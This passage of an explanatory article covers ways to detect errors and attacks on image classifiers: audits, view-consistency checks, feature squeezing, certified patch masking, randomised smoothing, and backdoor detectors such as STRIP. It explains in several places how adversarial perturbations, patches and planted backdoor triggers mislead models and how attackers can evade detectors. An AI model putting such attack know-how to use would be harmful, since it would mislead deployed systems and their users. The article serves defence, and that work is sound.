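If the audit finds no errors, the operator can be 95% confident that the error rate among unflagged answers is below about 1%. If the true rate were 6%, the audit would find about 18 errors, usually between 10 and 26, and the chance of finding none would be less than one in 100 million. Finding 18 errors would suggest a rate between about 4% and 9%.

An audit can also distinguish the two models in the two-view example that had the same 9% disagreement rate. The model with correlated errors is wrong on 6% of its agreed answers, and the model with independent errors is wrong on about 0.2%. An audit of 300 agreed answers from each would find about 18 errors for the first model and probably one or none for the second.

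Using a language model to label the audit data would undermine the audit. Kim and colleagues found that when one model grades another, it overrates models less accurate than itself, because it marks a wrong answer as right whenever it would have given the same one. Shared errors that passed the view check would then also pass the audit. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted labels to measure how accurate the judges are and identify which mistakes they share.

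A random audit can also miss errors in a rare class. Suppose 1% of patients have a certain disease and the model misses 88% of them with stable answers, as it did with drusen. These errors would affect less than 1% of all patients, and an audit of 300 would find only two or three on average. Even an audit that found no errors would not rule out that the model misses nearly every case of the disease. To measure the miss rate, the operator needs patients already known to have the disease. If the model missed 88% of 50 such patients, it would fail on about 44, far too many to attribute to chance.

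## Does the check hold against deliberate attacks?

Whether view agreement exposes a deliberate attack depends on what the attacker changed. Blurring a photograph often removes a faint change spread across the whole image, so the model's wrong answer changes between views. A printed sticker survives blurring, but a view that masks part of the image can cover it. A backdoor, a hidden trigger planted during training, can make the wrong answer more stable than a right one, so the operator has to look for too much agreement instead of too little.

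### Why a confident wrong answer can be fragile

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered, often too slightly for people to see, so that a model gets it wrong. The attacker tunes the change to one exact arrangement of pixels. Suppose a network's "dog" logit rises when neighbouring pixels alternate between slightly lighter and slightly darker. An attacker adds this pattern to a photograph of a fox, shifting each pixel's brightness up or down by two steps out of 255. The effects add up over thousands of pixels, and the network may become more confident in "dog" than it was in "fox". Blurring the photograph averages each pixel with its neighbours, so the lighter and darker steps largely cancel and the answer returns to "fox". As with the noisy photographs earlier, the blur can reveal an error that the network's confidence can't, because the network would probably still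 answer "dog" after blurring a photograph of a real dog that had produced the same logits.

A score that compares the views only with each other can miss an attack completely. If the model answers "dog" for the attacked photograph and "fox" for all eight views, the share of views that keep the original answer is 0/8, but the share of the most common answer is 8/8. Koziak and Guo's method for combining views relies on the same pattern. Each of their altered views includes some smoothing or frequency filtering, so the attack remains mostly in the unaltered image, which then agrees least with the others.

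### Feature squeezing

In *Feature Squeezing*, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) built a detector that simplifies an image, runs the model again and compares the two sets of class probabilities. One way to simplify the image is to round its pixel values. If only 0 and 1 are allowed, values below 0.5 become 0 and the rest become 1, so a pixel that an attacker raises from 0.1 to 0.4 still becomes 0. Another is median smoothing, which replaces each pixel with the median of a small window and so removes isolated extreme pixels.

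Attacks differ in which simplification exposes them. On CIFAR-10, median smoothing detected at least 98% of the examples from an attack that changes a few pixels strongly, while rounding to 32 levels detected at most 10%. Because the operator won't know which attack to expect, Xu and colleagues use several simplified versions and keep the largest difference:

$$s = \max_k \sum_c |p_c - p_c^{(k)}|$$

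The score is twice the total variation distance, so it runs from 0 to 2. The alarm threshold was set using only unattacked images, so that no more than 5% of them exceeded it, and was then tested on other images. The tests used up to eleven attacks per dataset, none of which was designed to evade the detector.

| Images | Successful attacks detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 98.2% | 4.0% |
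| CIFAR-10 | 84.5% | 4.9% |
| ImageNet | 85.9% | 8.3% |

These averages combine very different detection rates. On CIFAR-10, the detector caught every example from some attacks but only 21% of those from the fast gradient sign method, one of the oldest attacks. Xu and colleagues suspect that this attack makes larger changes, which their mild smoothing does not undo.

False alarms also matter more when attacks are rare. If 10 of 10,000 images are attacks, the CIFAR-10 detector would catch about 8 of them and raise about 490 false alarms. With a stricter threshold, it detected 62% of successful attacks and gave false alarms on 1.28% of images. At that setting, it would catch about 6 of the 10 attacks and raise about 130 false alarms.

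### Confidence and consistency under attack

In their preprint, Kalita and Singh also compared view agreement with confidence under attack, using the same 14 fully trained CIFAR-10 networks and six mild views as before. In each run they attacked 500 test images with projected gradient descent, which alters an image step by step to mislead the network while keeping the change to each pixel within a fixed limit. The AUROC here is the chance that a random unaltered image scores higher than a random attacked one.

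| Score | Budget 2/255 | Budget 4/255 | Budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.37 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| Share of kept answers | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| Consistency score | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Consistency score, noise view only | 0.58 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| Movement of internal features | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.89 |

The consistency score beat confidence in all 42 runs at every budget, as Kalita and Singh had predicted before the experiment. The AUROC for confidence fell below 0.5 because the attacked images usually had higher confidence than the unaltered ones. An operator could reverse the score and flag unusually high confidence, which would give an AUROC of 0.98 at the largest budget but only 0.63 at the smallest. That rule would also send the most confident answers on unaltered images to review, and those are the most likely to be right.

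The noise view did badly on its own, probably because it adds a random change without removing the attacker's change. Blurring and compression can remove part of the attack, but they leave more of a large change than of a small one. This may be why the full consistency score fell as the attack budget grew.

Kalita and Singh got the strongest result in the table by measuring how far each of the same six views moved the features in the network's last layer before the logits. These features can move a long way without changing the top answer, so they give a finer signal than counting flips, but measuring them requires access to the network's inner layers.

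Consistency also helped find the wrong answers themselves. On a mixture of unaltered and attacked images at the smallest budget, it ranked right answers above wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.32 for confidence. An attacker who knows the detector can defeat it, but in this test doing so cut the share of attacks that changed the answer from at least 98% to less than 10%.

### Masks that can guarantee an answer

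Mild blurring does little against a patch, a small region in which the attacker controls every pixel. An attacker can print a patch and stick it on a traffic sign. A mask of the right size can hide the patch, but the operator doesn't know where to put it. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) solves this with a set of overlapping masks, at least one of which covers the whole patch wherever it is.

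In a row of six pixels, three masks are enough to hide a patch two pixels wide wherever it falls, if mask A hides pixels 1 to 3, mask B hides pixels 3 to 5 and mask C hides pixels 4 to 6.

| Pixels under the patch | Masks that hide all of it |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | A |
| 2 and 3 | A |
| 3 and 4 | B |
| 4 and 5 | B and C |
| 5 and 6 | C |

Without mask B, the other two masks would each hide only part of a patch on pixels 3 and 4. In general, if masks are *m* pixels wide and neighbouring masks start at most *s* pixels apart, at least one mask fully hides any patch up to *m* − *s* + 1 pixels wide, which is 3 − 2 + 1 = 2 here. Using the same three positions for both rows and columns gives nine square masks on a six-by-six pixel grid. At least one of them fully hides a two-by-two patch in any of its 25 possible positions.

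Suppose a patch on a fox photograph makes the model answer "dog", and only one of the nine masks hides the patch. The model answers "fox" once and "dog" eight times, so a majority vote would give the wrong answer. PatchCleanser instead tests each minority answer. It keeps the mask that produced "fox" in place and adds each of the nine masks in turn. The first mask already hides the patch, so all nine new answers are "fox", and PatchCleanser returns "fox".

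If another mask had produced "cat" with the patch still showing, one of the added masks would have hidden the patch and changed the answer to "fox". PatchCleanser discards a minority answer when an added mask changes it. If no minority answer passes this test, it returns the majority answer. If the first nine answers all agree, it returns that answer without a second round.

The guarantee holds if the model classifies the clean image correctly under every pair of masks. Then the nine answers can't all be wrong, because at least one mask hides the patch. A wrong minority answer can't pass the second round, because one of the added masks hides the patch and restores the right answer. If the right answer is in the minority, the answer from the mask that hides the patch passes the second round. PatchCleanser therefore returns the right answer for any patch of the assumed size, regardless of the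 patch's content.

Checking this condition requires the label and a clean image. Xiang and colleagues therefore report certified accuracy, the share of labelled test images that meet the condition, and do not guarantee that any particular image in use is safe. On ImageNet, for a square patch covering 2% of the pixels, accuracy on clean images was 83.9% and certified accuracy was 62.1%.

If the answers for an unlabelled image agree under all the single masks, an operator can conclude that the patch can't have produced that answer, because one of the masks hid it. The answer may still be a stable error with some other cause. The reasoning also requires the patch to be no larger than assumed. In the row of six pixels, none of the three masks hides all of a patch on pixels 2 to 4.

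### What the masks cost

The covering argument holds for any classifier, but the share of certified images depends heavily on how well the model classifies masked images. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) compares PatchCleanser on ordinary networks and on networks trained to classify masked images, using a patch that covers 2.4% of a traffic-sign image.

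| Network | Certified, ordinary training | Certified, mask-aware training |
|---|---|---|
| Wide convolutional network | 1.7% | 53.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 4.8% | 60.0% |

With ordinary training, the defence slightly reduced accuracy under real digital patches. ResNet-50's accuracy was 76.6% without the defence and 74.6% with it, because the network misclassified many masked images. Mask-aware training raised the defended accuracy to 85.7% but lowered accuracy on clean images by 2.4 percentage points. Training for agreement can make errors stable, but certified accuracy rises only if the agreed answers are right. The researchers trained each network once and attacked the undefended model, so the certified figures are stronger evidence than those for particular patches.

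The check took 666 runs of the model per image, one for each of the 36 masks and one for each of the 630 pairs of masks. For 10,000 images, that is 6.7 million runs, compared with 90,000 for an ordinary check with eight views. In use, 36 runs are enough for an image whose single-mask answers all agree. Using fewer masks saves time, but each mask must then be larger and hides more of the picture.

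*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) removes the second round of masking, so the number of runs grows with the number of masks instead of its square. Its masks overlap more, so that a chosen number *k* of them hide the patch wherever it is. Lyu, Lin and colleagues report certified accuracy up to 13.4% higher than PatchCleanser's on ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and a ten-class subset of ImageNet. When the answers disagree, CertMask returns a class that appears exactly *k* times. This is safe only if no patch can make a wrong class appear exactly *k* times, and covering the patch does not ensure that by itself.

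Other recent work extends what the masks can certify. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) adapts PatchCleanser, which it describes as the state of the art for single-label images, to classifiers that give an image several labels. *MRCert* (2026) claims to be the first masking defence to certify recovery from images that already carry a patch when they reach a deployed model.

### Voting over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing gives a different kind of guarantee. It adds random noise separately to many copies of an image, runs the model on each and returns the most common answer. It abstains if the vote is too close to establish that one class would win more than half of all possible votes. The noise is usually much stronger than in a consistency check, so developers often train the network on noisy images to help it handle the noise.

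Suppose the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and the model answers "fox" on a share *p* of all noisy copies. If an attacker moves the image by a distance *d*, measured as the square root of the summed squared pixel changes, the new share of "fox" is at least

$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{d}{\sigma}\right)$$

Here Φ(*x*) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below *x*. "Fox" keeps more than half the votes as long as this value exceeds one half, which gives the certified distance:

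$$d < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

If 930 of 1,000 copies get the answer "fox", the operator can be 99.9% confident that *p* is at least 0.90. With σ at 0.25 and pixel values from 0 to 1, the certified distance is 0.32. If only 520 copies get "fox", the true share could be below one half, so the method abstains.

The certificate covers every change smaller than this distance, whatever method the attacker uses to find it. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and changing all of them by 2/255 moves the image a distance of 0.43. A certificate of 0.32 would therefore not cover every attack within 2/255 per pixel value, the smallest limit in Kalita and Singh's test. With noise as faint as theirs (σ = 0.01), a 99% share of the votes would certify a distance of only 0.02.

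A patch easily exceeds these distances. For example, changing every value in a five-by-five-pixel patch by 0.5 moves the image a distance of 4.3. Masks therefore suit attacks that make large changes to a small area, while smoothing suits attacks whose total change is small but may affect every pixel.

As Kalita and Singh point out, the certificate is probabilistic and applies to the smoothed classifier, not to the original network. It guarantees that the same class wins the vote, but that class can be wrong even on the clean image. The no-flip certificate described earlier covers only chosen alterations, not every small change an attacker might make.

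### When too much agreement is the warning

An attacker who can tamper with a model's training can plant a backdoor. The model then behaves normally unless the input contains a trigger, such as a small sticker, which makes it give the attacker's chosen answer. Because the trigger works on any photograph, the answer hardly depends on the rest of the picture. An ordinary consistency check would therefore give a triggered input a high score and accept it.

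*STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) uses this stability as a warning sign. It distorts an incoming image heavily, for example by laying other images over it, and measures how much the model's answers vary. Suppose the operator blends a clean fox photograph with eight others, and the model answers "fox" three times, "dog" three times and "cat" twice. The entropy of these answers is 1.08. If the photograph carries a trigger for "cat" and the model answers "cat" for all eight blends, the entropy is zero, and STRIP raises an alarm because the entropy is too low.

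Unlike the views discussed so far, these blends are not meant to preserve the right answer. A fox blended with a dog may have no single right answer, so a normal model's output should change for some blends. The operator can run both kinds of test on one image and treat low agreement under mild views and high agreement under heavy distortion as separate alarms.

*Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method* (2019) extends STRIP beyond images. The detector distorts several copies of the input in different ways, calculates the entropy of the predicted classes and compares it with a fixed threshold. It needs only the model's outputs. Masking can also work if the trigger is small. PatchCleanser's guarantee does not depend on how the network was trained, so it also covers a trigger that fits inside the assumed patch, provided the network classifies the clean image correctly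 under every pair of masks.

The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) includes TeCo, a more recent detector that checks how consistent a model's predictions are under controlled corruptions. It also describes attacks that form or adjust the trigger only when the model is in use, and argues that researchers must test defences against them. A detector that worked on one fixed sticker in 2019 may not work on these attacks.

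Excess stability is also a poor signal for some tasks. *TimeGuard* (2026) tested several of these detectors on models that forecast time series. On one traffic dataset, STRIP's AUROC for telling triggered inputs from clean ones was 0.52 for one attack and 0.50 for another, and TeCo's was 0.56 and 0.48. This is probably because a forecast is a set of numbers that shift whenever the input does, so the trigger has no class to hold fixed. STRIP also took 278 seconds on 200 inputs, compared with 2.5 seconds for the forecasts alone.

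For vision transformers, *DetectViT* (2026) compares the network's attention heads, the parts that each weigh which regions of an image matter, during a single run, so it needs no altered copies of the image. On three attacks that use patches as triggers, this signal alone gave near-perfect detection. One competing detector, which relies on alterations such as blurring, took up to 4.29 seconds per image, more than 300 times as long as DetectViT. However, DetectViT requires access to the network's attention values, whereas STRIP needs only the model's answers.
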